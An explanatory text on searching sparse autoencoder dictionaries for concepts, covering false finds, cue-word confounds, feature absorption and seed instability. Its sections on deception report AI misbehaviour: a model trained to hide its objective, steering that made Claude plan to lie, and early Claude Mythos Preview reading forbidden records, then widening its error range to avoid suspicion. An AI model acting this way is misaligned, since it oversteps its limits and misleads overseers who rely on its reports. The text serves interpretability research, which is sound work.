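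The same design works for word forms, by comparing "actor" with "actors", and for languages, by comparing English sentences with German ones. For English and Spanish, "nurse" and "enfermera" are a better choice than "actor", which is spelled the same in both languages, so a feature for the spelling would look like a feature for the meaning. For languages with different scripts, Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest also writing the same text in another script, to separate the effect of the language from the effect of its script.

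To find out whether the model uses a feature, change its value in sentences where it fires naturally and ask the model who will see whom. The edit should leave everything else in the activation alone, including whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here h is the original activation, D contains the feature directions, and z and z′ are the feature values before and after the change. If you replace h with the edited reconstruction instead, a wrong answer could come from reconstruction error. A feature for the actor as subject should affect the answer to "Who will see the chef?" much more than the answer to "Whom will the chef see?" when the roles are reversed.

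## How a search for an expected concept produces false finds

A search for a chosen concept nearly always returns something, because some feature has to rank first. If the dictionary has no feature for the concept, the search returns features that ranked highest by chance or that respond to something else in the texts. Their top-activating examples can still look convincing to someone who already has the concept in mind.

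### How many features pass by chance

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups of texts didn't differ. At a threshold of 0.01, a feature with no connection to the concept has a 1% chance of passing. A dictionary of 65,536 such features would produce about 655 false finds, and about half of them, 328, would fire more on the texts with the concept.

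Reading the labels of those 328 features doesn't solve the problem. A researcher looking for deception, for example, might accept a label about fraud, disguise, secrets or betrayal. If one label in 200 is close enough to accept, one or two of the features that passed the test will have a fitting label purely by chance.

The real number is usually lower, because dead features and features that fire on only one or two texts can't pass most tests. But 655 is the count for a single search, and searching six layers would give about 3,900. Trying several ranking scores adds fewer false finds, since the scores tend to rank many of the same features highly.

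The choice of which text to analyze is easier to overlook. A forum post, *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession*, studied a model trained to hide its objective. The difference between concealment and confession appeared when the analysis covered only the assistant's responses, and disappeared when it covered whole conversations. Responses may well be the right text to analyze, and the result held up on separate releases of the data. But anyone who tries both and reports the better result has had two chances to find a difference, which makes a false find more likely.

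The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.01 / 65,536, or about 0.00000015, and the expected number of false finds falls from 655 to 0.01. Trying more layers or methods adds tests, so the correction must include those too. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla checked whether steering vectors for 950 concepts contained the matching features more often than chance would predict, and corrected for all 20 combinations of steering method and layer. None of the 20 passed the corrected threshold.

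Another remedy is to repeat the test on new texts. Of 655 chance finds, only about seven would pass a second test at the same threshold.

Small contrast sets are especially risky when researchers rank features by effect size without a statistical test. If feature values followed a bell curve, the highest-scoring of 65,536 features unrelated to the concept would typically have a Cohen's d of about 1.5 with 20 texts in each set, nearly twice the conventional threshold for a large effect. With 1,000 texts in each set, the highest d would be only about 0.19.

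*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict social emotions. Testing each of the thousands of small volumes in a brain scan separately produces false finds by chance, as does testing thousands of features. The paper argues that interpretability researchers should also test their explanations against specific alternatives. For a feature found with contrast sets, the most important alternative is usually that it responds to wording rather than to the concept.

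### When the difference is real but the label is wrong

Suppose someone is looking for a feature that represents promises. They collect texts that contain the word "promise" and compare them with texts on other subjects. The table gives invented firing rates for two features.

| Kind of text | Example | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise, with the word | "I promise to pay you on Friday." | 96% | 94% |
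| Neither | "The shop was busy on Friday." | 1% | 3% |
| Promise, without the word | "You'll have the money by Friday." | 6% | 71% |
| The word, but no promise | "The film promises two hours of car chases." | 90% | 8% |

The search uses only the top two rows, where feature A looks slightly better. The other two rows show that A is a feature for the word. More texts of the first two kinds or a stricter p-value threshold wouldn't reveal this, because the difference that A detects is real.

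Searches often end with a feature that could be either a real or a false find. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) started from a reward signal and ranked features by the difference in their average activation between two classes of text. One of the highest-ranked features fires on "think", "remember" and "must", which sounds like reasoning, but it also fires on common function words. The paper calls the reasoning interpretation suggestive and doesn't claim that the feature causes any reasoning.

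### Testing "reasoning" features

Several earlier studies had reported features for reasoning, which they found by comparing step-by-step answers with other text. Ma and colleagues, in work presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tried to refute such findings systematically. They required a genuine reasoning feature to meet three conditions:

- It fires reliably on reasoning and much less on other text.
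- It doesn't fire on other text just because that text contains phrases like "therefore" or "let us consider".
- It keeps firing when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words.

The study tested 22 configurations across six open models, each a combination of model, layer, reasoning texts and ranking score. The reasoning texts came from one of two collections, one on hard maths problems and the other on questions from many subjects. The comparison texts came from a general collection of web text. Each configuration used 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 comparison texts, all cut to 64 tokens.

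Candidate features had to pass a Bonferroni-corrected test and have a Cohen's d of at least 0.3 and an AUC of at least 0.6. Ma and colleagues then kept the top 100. Hardly any of the candidates can have passed these thresholds by chance.

#### Inserting cue words

For each candidate feature, the researchers found the tokens on which it fired most strongly and inserted a few of them into 500 ordinary texts. They tried eight ways to insert them, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or adding a short phrase. They again used Cohen's d to measure how much the feature's activation rose compared with the unaltered texts, and kept the largest of the eight results.

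The table combines the 14 main configurations, which have 1,400 candidates between them. Some features were candidates in both collections and count twice.

| Rise after insertion (Cohen's d) | Category | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Token-driven | 44% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Partially token-driven | 12% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Weakly token-driven | 18% |
| Below 0.2, or not significant | Context-dependent | 26% |

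Inserted tokens activated 45 to 90 percent of candidates across the study's main configurations, including weak effects. The range is 29 to 75 percent when only medium and large effects are counted. Including the eight additional configurations widens the first range to 43 to 96 percent. In the two Gemma 2 models, at most 8 percent of candidates showed a large effect, so the problem varies a lot between models and dictionaries.

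Keeping the best of eight results favours the cue-word explanation, but luck can explain little of this. With 500 texts in each group, an unaffected feature would have less than a 1 percent chance of reaching a d of 0.2 at least once in eight attempts.

The share of a feature's usual response that cue words reproduce depends on whether we compare averages or medians. For one layer of Gemma 3 12B, Ma and colleagues report that the candidate features' average activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 on the same kind of text with three cue tokens inserted, and 558 on reasoning text. By this measure, the insertions produced almost the whole effect of real reasoning, but a few very strong features dominate the averages. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so for a more typical candidate the insertions produced only about a third of the effect. The comparison also lacks texts with unrelated words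 inserted, which would show how much of the rise comes from disrupting the text.

#### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Context-dependent features might still have been genuine, so Ma and colleagues gave up to 20 of them per configuration to Gemini 3 Pro. The model read each feature's strongest tokens and passages, and guessed what pattern the feature detects. It then wrote texts of two kinds:

- texts without reasoning that contain the pattern, which counted against the feature if its activation was more than half of its maximum on the reasoning texts
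- paraphrases of the feature's top reasoning passages, which counted against it if its activation was less than 5 percent of that maximum

For a feature with a maximum of 40, the thresholds would be 20 and 2. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round until it had three successes of each kind or had completed ten rounds, and then gave a verdict.

None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations or the 117 from the three additional models counted as genuine. One feature seemed to respond to reasoning that splits a problem into parts, but it also fired strongly on advice about packing china and ironing shirts. Gemini interpreted it as detecting words like "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step instructions.

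Any imperfect feature could eventually fail a test like this. A feature that gave the wrong response to 10 percent of Gemini's texts would have an 89 percent chance of making at least three errors of a given kind in 50 attempts. But about three quarters of the features failed within two rounds, or ten attempts of each kind. A feature with that error rate would have about a 7 percent chance of failing that quickly on a given kind, so most of these features must be much less reliable, at least on texts designed to fool them.

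Some of the published counterexamples are questionable, however. Two that were supposed to contain no reasoning seem to contain simple practical reasoning. In one, someone assembling a bookshelf looks for pre-drilled holes to work out which board goes at the bottom. In the other, someone checks whether a car's tyres need air. Some paraphrases also lose the reasoning they were meant to preserve. In one original passage, the writer thinks about which areas of AI are getting the most attention, but its apparent paraphrase states only that generative AI is advancing rapidly.

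Other examples are convincing. A feature that fired on a child's arithmetic problem about stickers did not fire on the same subtraction written without "I", "first" and "need to". Gemini proposed the interpretations, wrote the tests and gave the verdicts, so the zero result would have been more persuasive with a separate judge who didn't know how each feature had responded.

The features the search selected also depended heavily on which reasoning texts it used. At the same layer of the same Gemma 3 model, the maths collection and the general collection shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features. If the search had mostly found features for reasoning in general, the two lists should have overlapped much more.

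#### The steering check

Finally, Ma and colleagues took the top three features at one layer of Gemma 3 12B and steered with each at twice its maximum. They measured accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Feature steered | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

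The fall from 37.9 to 13.6 percent is large, although the paper describes the effects as minimal changes or degradations. A score of 13.6 percent is also below the 25 percent that guessing among four options would give, so the model was probably often failing to give a usable answer. Steering this strongly can disrupt a model whatever the feature represents, so ablation would have been a better test.

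### Why sparsity can favour the cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features for cue words. They treat the activation on a reasoning text as the sum of two parts:

h = a v + b g

Here v is the direction of a cue that reasoning texts share, such as the word "wait", and *a* is the cue's strength. The term b g represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. It is spread randomly over *n* other directions, and its average squared length, or energy, is b².

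The theorem gives the autoencoder a perfect dictionary, with one feature for each of these directions, all perpendicular. Without a sparsity penalty, it would recover the whole activation. With the L1 penalty, it moves every value towards zero by λ/2 and drops any value smaller than that. The average energy it recovers from the varying part is then at most:

b² × √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / 2b

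Suppose there are 100 varying directions and λ is 0.4b. Then u is 2, and the formula gives 0.054b², so the autoencoder recovers at most about 5 percent of the varying part's energy. The exact average is about 1.2 percent. The autoencoder recovers so little because the energy is spread over so many directions that a typical value in any one of them is 0.1b, and the penalty removes everything below 0.2b.

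A cue with the same total energy has a single value of b, which the penalty reduces to 0.8b, preserving 64 percent of the energy. With only four varying directions, the autoencoder would also recover about half of the varying part, so the imbalance comes from the number of directions. A second theorem gives a similar result for TopK. If the autoencoder keeps only one value, it recovers at most about 13 percent of the energy in 100 varying directions.

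This explains how a search could return cue words even if the model represents much more than those words. It doesn't show that reasoning lacks a feature of its own, because the theorem assumes that reasoning texts have only the cue in common. If the model had one direction for revising a plan, regardless of wording, the autoencoder could preserve it as easily as it preserves "wait". The theorem also assumes a fixed dictionary, but a real autoencoder learns its directions and can adapt them to common patterns in the varying part.

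### Is the definition too strict?

Ma and colleagues call their definition "intentionally strict" and limit their conclusions to single features selected using contrast sets. Their results don't rule out that a feature responds partly to a cue and partly to reasoning, or that the model spreads information about reasoning across many features or represents it nonlinearly.

Few well-known features would meet an equally strict definition of their own concepts. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on other bridges, and the "living room" feature mostly fails on French text. Reasoning is also a much broader category than either concept. It includes arithmetic, planning and checking for mistakes, so a feature that perfectly detects one of these could fail a test for reasoning in general.

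Still, the strict definition suits the claim being tested, because saying that a feature represents reasoning implies that it would respond to the same reasoning phrased differently. A feature for "First, I need to" can help someone collect step-by-step answers from a large set of texts, provided its label names that phrase.

Later work suggests that the unit of text matters. Wang and colleagues come closest to a reply. They trained dictionaries on longer passages and found a feature that still detected most backtracking without the cue words. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) gives each whole step of reasoning one set of feature values and trains a classifier on them to predict whether the step is correct. This is consistent with the information being spread over many features, although a classifier can also rely on wording. In contrast, *Thinking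 vs. NoThinking* (2026) found that the features active during explicit reasoning are closely tied to syntax.

The study gives strong evidence against the usual way of finding reasoning features, but much weaker evidence about whether sparse autoencoders can represent reasoning. Comparing maths solutions with web text was a poor way to isolate reasoning, since the two also differ in subject, style and use of the first person.

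### A concept is not a behaviour

A correct feature label can still lead to a false conclusion. If a feature fires on text about deception, the model represents something about deception, but it may not be deceiving anyone. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported features for secrecy, manipulation and treachery in Claude 3 Sonnet, and warned readers to distinguish between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying".

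The feature for biding one's time fires on a passage about a man who stays silent for ten years while hoping for revenge. The feature for treacherous turns fires on text about companies that win over their users and then bring in advertisements. Even an honest model needs such concepts to understand novels and business news and to recognise scams.

All four combinations of feature and behaviour are possible:

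| | The model deceives | The model is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Deception feature fires | It plans a lie and represents it as one | It summarises a novel about fraud |
| Deception feature is silent | It misleads the user without representing this as deception | It gives a recipe |

The bottom left case is the least intuitive. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates it with sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with people to please them. A person can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even without having the concept. Sycophancy is more like a character trait, and a model could have it in the same way.

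Chalmers also points out that active concepts don't determine what a system represents about them. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It could also represent a complete proposition as a goal, a fact or a supposition. A list of active features doesn't normally distinguish these cases.

Steering a model doesn't establish how it normally behaves either. When Templeton and colleagues set the secrecy feature to five times its maximum, Claude planned to lie to the user. When they set a feature for hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum, Claude wrote racist text. They note that this doesn't mean the model would say such things in normal operation, and compare steering to forcing the model to do something its training taught it to resist.

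"Scaling Monosemanticity" also describes a search that started from a behaviour. When asked to forget a word, Claude falsely claimed that it had. A feature for internal conflict was active just before this answer, and turning it up made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget. A search only for features labelled "deception" could have missed this one.

When a behaviour is rare, a feature that detects most cases of it can also fire mostly on answers without it. Suppose a model deceives in one answer out of 1,000, and a feature fires on 90 percent of the deceptive answers and 2 percent of the honest ones. In 100,000 answers, it will fire on 90 deceptive ones and 1,998 honest ones, so only about 4 percent of the answers it fires on will be deceptive.

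### A dispute over deception features

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) used features labelled as deception and role-play to study whether Llama 3.3 70B is honest about consciousness. The experimenters prompted the model to attend to its own processing, then asked it whether it was conscious and turned the features up or down. The model claimed to have experiences more often when the features were turned down and less often when they were turned up.

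To check whether the features affect honesty in general, the study also steered them on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. But a model can repeat a misconception without lying, so a change in those answers wouldn't show that the features track lies, or that the model is lying when it denies being conscious.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested deception features while models were lying. In its game, players benefit from hiding their faction, and all 38 models tested lied about theirs. The paper examined dictionaries for Gemma and Llama models, including some from Goodfire, which also supplied the features for the consciousness study. Features with automatic labels about deception seldom fired during the lies, and turning them up or down didn't stop the lying.

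The two studies may have used different features, so the second doesn't directly refute the first. The features in the consciousness experiment clearly affected what the model said about itself. But role-play features could do that by changing which character the model speaks as, without making it lie. Unless the same features also track lies about facts the model is known to represent, there is little reason to use them to detect lies about a question whose answer nobody knows.

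Features are more informative alongside a record of what the model did. In April 2026, Anthropic examined rare cases in which early versions of Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule and covered it up. In one, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, but it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer to its task. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. Later, the model widened the error range on its answer so that it wouldn't look suspiciously accurate, and features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active.

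The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* infers from such cases that these versions "were aware their actions were deceptive". The timing, the model's written reasoning and its actions all support this. But the features alone would support only a weaker conclusion, because the model was writing about how to avoid looking suspicious, and a feature for that subject should fire no matter who is trying to avoid suspicion. It would be useful to check whether the same features fire when the model describes someone else's cover-up or writes similar code with permission.

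Another experiment in the same investigation shows that a feature's subject can be a poor guide to its effect. Anthropic steered a feature for unsafe and risky code in a case where the model had searched for login credentials it shouldn't use. Turning the feature down reduced the searching, but so did turning it up moderately, because the model more often recognised the task as unsafe and refused. In some other cases, a moderate increase made the bad action more common, and refusals took over only at higher strengths.

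### A procedure against expectation

The following steps make it harder to find a concept just by expecting it. They use the example of promises.

1. **Write the prediction first.** Choose the dictionary, the layer, the ranking score and the number of candidates to examine. State what would count as a success, such as "one of the top ten features will fire on at least half of promises without the word 'promise', and on at most 5 percent of texts that use the word in another sense". If you change anything after seeing results, treat the next search as a new one and test it on new texts.

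2. **Match the contrast sets.** Pair "I'll bring the keys tonight" with several near neighbours that aren't promises. "She'll bring the keys tonight" rules out a feature for the future tense, and "I might bring the keys tonight" rules out one for the speaker's own actions. Include promises with and without the obvious words, and keep subject, length and style the same on both sides.

3. **Add control concepts.** Run the same search for related concepts, such as threats and predictions, and for groupings that mean nothing. Shuffling the labels that say which texts contain a promise is a good way to create the latter. If the best feature from 100 shuffled searches beats your real one eight times, the p-value is about (8 + 1) / (100 + 1), or 0.09. Each shuffled search should include every layer and score you tried, so that the result accounts for those choices too.

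4. **Label blind.** Mix passages from your candidates with passages from randomly chosen features, and give them to a person or a language model that doesn't know which concept you are looking for. Then ask a second judge whether any of the labels mean "promise". If you ask directly whether the passages contain promises, the question suggests the answer.

5. **Test on held-out text.** Set the firing threshold on the original texts and leave it there. Measure specificity and sensitivity on new texts from a different source, and correct for the number of candidates you test. With five candidates, an overall threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.01 for each.

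6. **Try to break the label.** Have someone else write paraphrases that avoid the cue words, and texts that use them without making a promise. Before anyone looks at the activations, a separate judge should decide which of these texts contain a promise. That prevents disputes like the one over the bookshelf. Report the failure rate on each kind of text, because enough attempts will produce a few counterexamples for almost any feature.

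A claim about the model's behaviour needs a further comparison. To support a link to deception by the model, a feature should separate answers in which the model demonstrably misled someone from both honest answers to the same questions and honest answers that discuss deception. Testing a claim that training made the model deceptive also requires running the same texts through the model from before that training. In the study of concealment and confession, this comparison showed that some features came from the deceptive training, while others were existing language patterns that the training had amplified.

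## When no feature for the expected concept turns up

Suppose a search for promises follows all of those steps and no feature passes. The model may not represent promises as a separate concept, it may represent them in a way that this dictionary doesn't capture, or the dictionary may have a suitable feature that the search overlooked. Tests show that a feature is often missing even for concepts that a model certainly knows.

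### The missing London boroughs

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested how completely their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries covered families of concepts, such as cities or chemical elements. They took three steps for each concept:

1. They gave Claude a short prompt that ended with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which features fired on the last token.
2. They took the five features that fired most strongly and had Claude write a label for each.
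3. A person read the labels and judged whether any of them named the concept, or part of it, as the main thing the feature responds to.

A label about mid-20th-century physicists *such as* Feynman would fail. One about mid-20th-century physicists, *especially* Feynman, would just pass.

Claude could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features in their largest dictionary for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. The missing features for the other dozen or so didn't mean that Claude didn't know those boroughs.

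The dictionary may have features for somewhat more than 60 percent of the boroughs, because a feature that ranked sixth or had a bad label would count as missing. It covers only the middle layer, and Claude may represent some boroughs more clearly at other layers.

### How common a concept has to be

Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it occurs in text. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single-word names with few other meanings and counted how often each appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Elements mentioned often in this text almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones didn't.

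In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was roughly, or slightly below, one divided by the number of alive features. If a concept's frequency multiplied by the number of alive features is near 1, the chance is therefore about even. A feature is likely if the product is much higher and unlikely if it is much lower.

| Frequency of the concept | 65,536 alive features | 12 million alive features |
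|---|---|---|
| 100 per million tokens | 6.6 | 1,200 |
| 15 per million tokens | 1.0 | 180 |
| 1 per million tokens | 0.07 | 12 |
| 1 per 12 million tokens | 0.005 | 1.0 |
| 1 per billion tokens | 0.00007 | 0.01 |

A million tokens is about the length of eight novels. In the smaller dictionary, a concept needs about 15 mentions in that much text to have an even chance of getting a feature. In the larger one, which has as many features as the largest Claude dictionary has live ones, one mention in about a hundred novels is enough. So we would expect the smaller dictionary to have no feature for something that comes up once per million tokens, whether or not the model represents it.

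Templeton and colleagues suggest the rule may be connected to Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common item is about 1/*n* as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary with *N* features covers roughly the *N* most common concepts, then the rarest of them has a frequency proportional to 1/*N*.

The rule comes from one layer of one model and one type of autoencoder, so it may not hold elsewhere. It is also hard to apply to a concept like making a promise, because counting the word "promise" misses every promise made without it.

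The text used to train these dictionaries closely resembled Claude's own training data, so Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a concept has to be common in the dictionary's training text or in the model's to get a feature. Other evidence suggests that the dictionary's text matters a lot. A commenter on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* described a dictionary trained only on chess data, in which every feature was about chess. The frequency of a legal concept in court judgments is therefore the wrong number to use for a dictionary trained on English web pages.

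Sparse autoencoders can also lack features for rare concepts in image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looked for features that match attributes people marked in photographs of birds. It found no dedicated feature for purple underparts, which very few of the birds have.

### Several features that add up to a concept

A dictionary can also represent a concept without giving it a feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City. If one feature stands for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State, the two together specify the city. Similarly, a feature for "actor" and a feature for subjects can together represent the actor as subject.

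A sparse autoencoder might represent New York City with two features that both fire on it, one of which also fires on Chicago and the other on Buffalo. A search that scores features one at a time would probably miss this combination, because neither feature alone looks like a good match for New York City.

### Feature absorption

Broad concepts can also go missing because the autoencoder merges them with other concepts. If one concept always comes with another, merging the two lets the autoencoder use one fewer feature. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this "feature absorption" and traced it to the sparsity penalty.

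The word "short" always starts with S. Suppose "short" and "starts with S" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation is their sum. If each direction has its own feature, both features have a value of 1, and the L1 penalty is 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same activation with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the single feature, and the general feature for S ends up not activating on "short". In a TopK dictionary, replacing two active features with one frees one of the *k* places for another feature.

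Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known directions. When the directions occurred independently, an autoencoder with four features recovered all of them. When the second direction occurred only together with the first, the first feature stopped firing whenever both were present, and the second feature's direction became a combination of the two.

They then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B. They gave the model prompts that stated the first letters of a few words, such as T for "tartan", and ended with a word, such as "dog", whose first letter the model had to fill in. They trained a probe for each letter on the model's activations at that last word, then looked for the feature closest to each probe. The features never did as well as the probes in any of the Gemma Scope dictionaries they tested.

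In one dictionary at layer 3, feature 6510 seems to represent words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Feature 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead. Feature 1085's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the S probe as feature 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the S direction.

Removing feature 1085 affected whether the model gave S as the first letter far more than removing any other feature. The effect disappeared when the researchers took the S direction out of feature 1085 and removed only the rest. So the model represented the fact that "short" starts with S, and the dictionary contained that information, but in a different feature from the one anyone would have checked.

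Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, and more of it in larger or sparser ones. A larger dictionary is more likely to have a feature for a rare concept, but its features for broad concepts are more likely to miss some cases. If specific features absorb most of the common cases, the general feature may fire only on the remaining cases, and its label may not mention the broad concept.

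Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts a case only if none of the general features activate and a single other feature has a much larger effect than the rest. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token. *SAEBench* (2025) avoids the layer limit by comparing how much each feature contributes along the probe's direction, without ablating anything.

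Absorption doesn't explain every silent feature, though. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) repeated the first-letter test on other dictionaries. In some of the sparsest ones, the best features for a letter fired on only 9 to 70 percent of the tokens that start with that letter, and no other feature absorbed the rest.

### Concepts on curves and surfaces

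Some concepts are hard to find because they don't correspond to a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied days of the week, years, ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for each lie on a curve or curved surface, called a manifold, with similar values close together. The model uses this arrangement. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" cluster to the centre of the "Thursday" cluster, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

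In a simplified example of such a concept, the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, about 51 degrees apart, and one sparse autoencoder feature points at Wednesday. Without a constant in the encoder, the feature's value is 1 on Wednesday, 0.62 on Tuesday and Thursday, and 0 on the other days, so its label might be "midweek". With a threshold above 0.62, it would be active only on Wednesday. Several such features can cover the whole circle without any of them representing the day of the week in general.

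Bhalla and colleagues found this kind of pattern in five types of dictionary. Most of the dictionaries represented years with some features for the last digit, each of which fires on every tenth year, and others for the decade. Someone looking for a single "year" feature would find only these partial ones, and might conclude that the model has no general representation of time.

The fragments are hard to collect by searching near one of them, because features for different parts of the same curve needn't have similar directions. It works better to look at which features fire together and which exclude each other. Bhalla and colleagues borrowed a formula from physics, the Ising model, for the probability of each combination of active features:

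p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

Here sᵢ is 1 if feature *i* fires and −1 if it doesn't, and hᵢ accounts for how often it fires overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if features *i* and *j* fire together more than their frequencies would predict, and negative if they fire together less. A Wednesday feature and a Saturday feature would have a strongly negative J, which marks them as related just as a positive one would.

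Grouping features by the strength of J recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. But many features respond to more than one thing, which makes the groups less distinct. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround.

### Different runs, different features

A dictionary may also lack a feature by chance, because training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries that differed only in their seed. They counted a feature as shared if comparing encoder rows and comparing decoder directions both matched it to the same feature in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

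For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30 percent of them. For the much smaller Pythia-160M, dictionaries of about 32,000 features shared 42 percent. Across nine Pythia runs, about 35 percent of a typical dictionary's features appeared in no other run. Some of these unshared features had excellent labels. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another run had a similarity of only 0.10.

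Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2, enough to estimate how often each feature reappears across runs. On average, features reappeared about 75 percent of the time. These dictionaries were smaller than those of Paulo and Belrose, who had found that smaller dictionaries overlap more. The two studies also used different models and matching rules, so neither figure is a general rate.

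Features differ widely in how reliably they reappear, which the average doesn't show. 52 percent of features came back in at least 95 percent of runs, while 10 percent came back in at most 5 percent. Longer training reduced the share of these unstable features only to about 8 percent. If every feature had a 75 percent chance of appearing in each new run, only 1.6 percent would be missing from all three of three further runs. A feature with a 5 percent chance would still be missing from all of ten further runs 60 percent of the time.

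Chance misses may matter less for concepts than one would think from these numbers. The labels of unstable features mentioned parts of words 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable features. Stable features more often concerned phrases, grammar or meaning. Removing unstable features also damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

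Together, the unstable features cover nearly the same region of activation space in every run, so they aren't random noise either, but each run divides that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial directions, 20 of which lay in one shared plane. Every run recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that runs differ for a similar reason, because local features can cover a curve in many equally good ways.

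Feature stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. With the L1 penalty, fewer than 1 percent of the GPT-2 features were unstable, but the reconstructions were worse than with TopK at a similar sparsity.

### Features named in advance

Robert Huben made an early criticism on this point in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (June 2024). Besides asking about specificity, Huben asked how likely an autoencoder is to find a feature that matters. Huben wanted to see "called-shot" features, which researchers name before looking for them.

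Huben had reason to doubt that autoencoders could find the expected features. Three months earlier, Huben had reported in the newsletter *From AI to ZI* that autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board-state features in a model that plays Othello, even though simple linear classifiers can recover the board from such a model almost perfectly.

Huben tested the Claude dictionaries by taking 22 features from a published list of safety-relevant features in the smallest dictionary and looking for related entries in the list for the largest dictionary. Seven had a counterpart. For example, a feature for villainous plots to take over the world matched one for a desire to seize power. The other 15, including features for phishing attacks, political revolution, and friends who betray each other, had none. Huben concluded that whether an autoencoder finds even a crucial feature may depend on the training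 seed.

A commenter replied that the published lists were probably not exhaustive, and estimated an 80 percent chance that the largest dictionary had features for at least some of the missing 15. Huben agreed that this was plausible but wondered how the researchers had found their features, since some entries in the two lists matched so closely.

The commenter's objection seems right. The tally compares two selections from the dictionaries, so it can't show how many features recur in the full dictionaries. But Huben's broader worry is well supported. Later measurements of different seeds confirmed that some features depend on chance, and the borough test used concepts named in advance.

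### Training on text rich in the concept

The most direct remedy is to add more text about the concept to the dictionary's training data. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Circuits Updates* for September 2024, after finding few features specific to biological weapons in their largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. The most relevant features were for dangerous or illegal items in general, such as bombs and drugs. When they added synthetic text about biological weapons, the new dictionary had much more specific features, including one for modifying pathogens. They suggest that covering everything a model represents at one layer might take more computing power than training the model did, so it makes sense to choose the subjects that matter most.

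Researchers can also adapt an existing dictionary. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, used about 9,000 tokens from physics papers to retrieve 14 million tokens of similar text from a general collection, then continued training a dictionary for Gemma 2B on that text. The dictionary's features then covered more of the rare words in physics papers. Each training experiment took less than 12 hours on four graphics cards. Training on the small starting sample several times made the dictionary better on physics papers but worse on physics questions in another format, probably because it had learned the style of the papers.

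Continued training can damage the rest of the dictionary. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, tried it on United Nations debates, and the share of variance that the dictionary explained on general text fell from 0.72 to 0.52. Their alternative leaves the first dictionary alone and trains a second one, with only 1,024 features, to predict what the first gets wrong:

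x ≈ x̂ + ê

Here x̂ is the first reconstruction, and ê is the second dictionary's estimate of its error. For a Qwen model whose first dictionary was trained on educational web pages, adding ê raised the explained variance on Russian text from 0.46 to 0.73 and hardly changed the results on general text. Training the second dictionary took a billion tokens for each subject. These figures measure only reconstruction, so a researcher still has to check whether any of the new features matches the expected concept.

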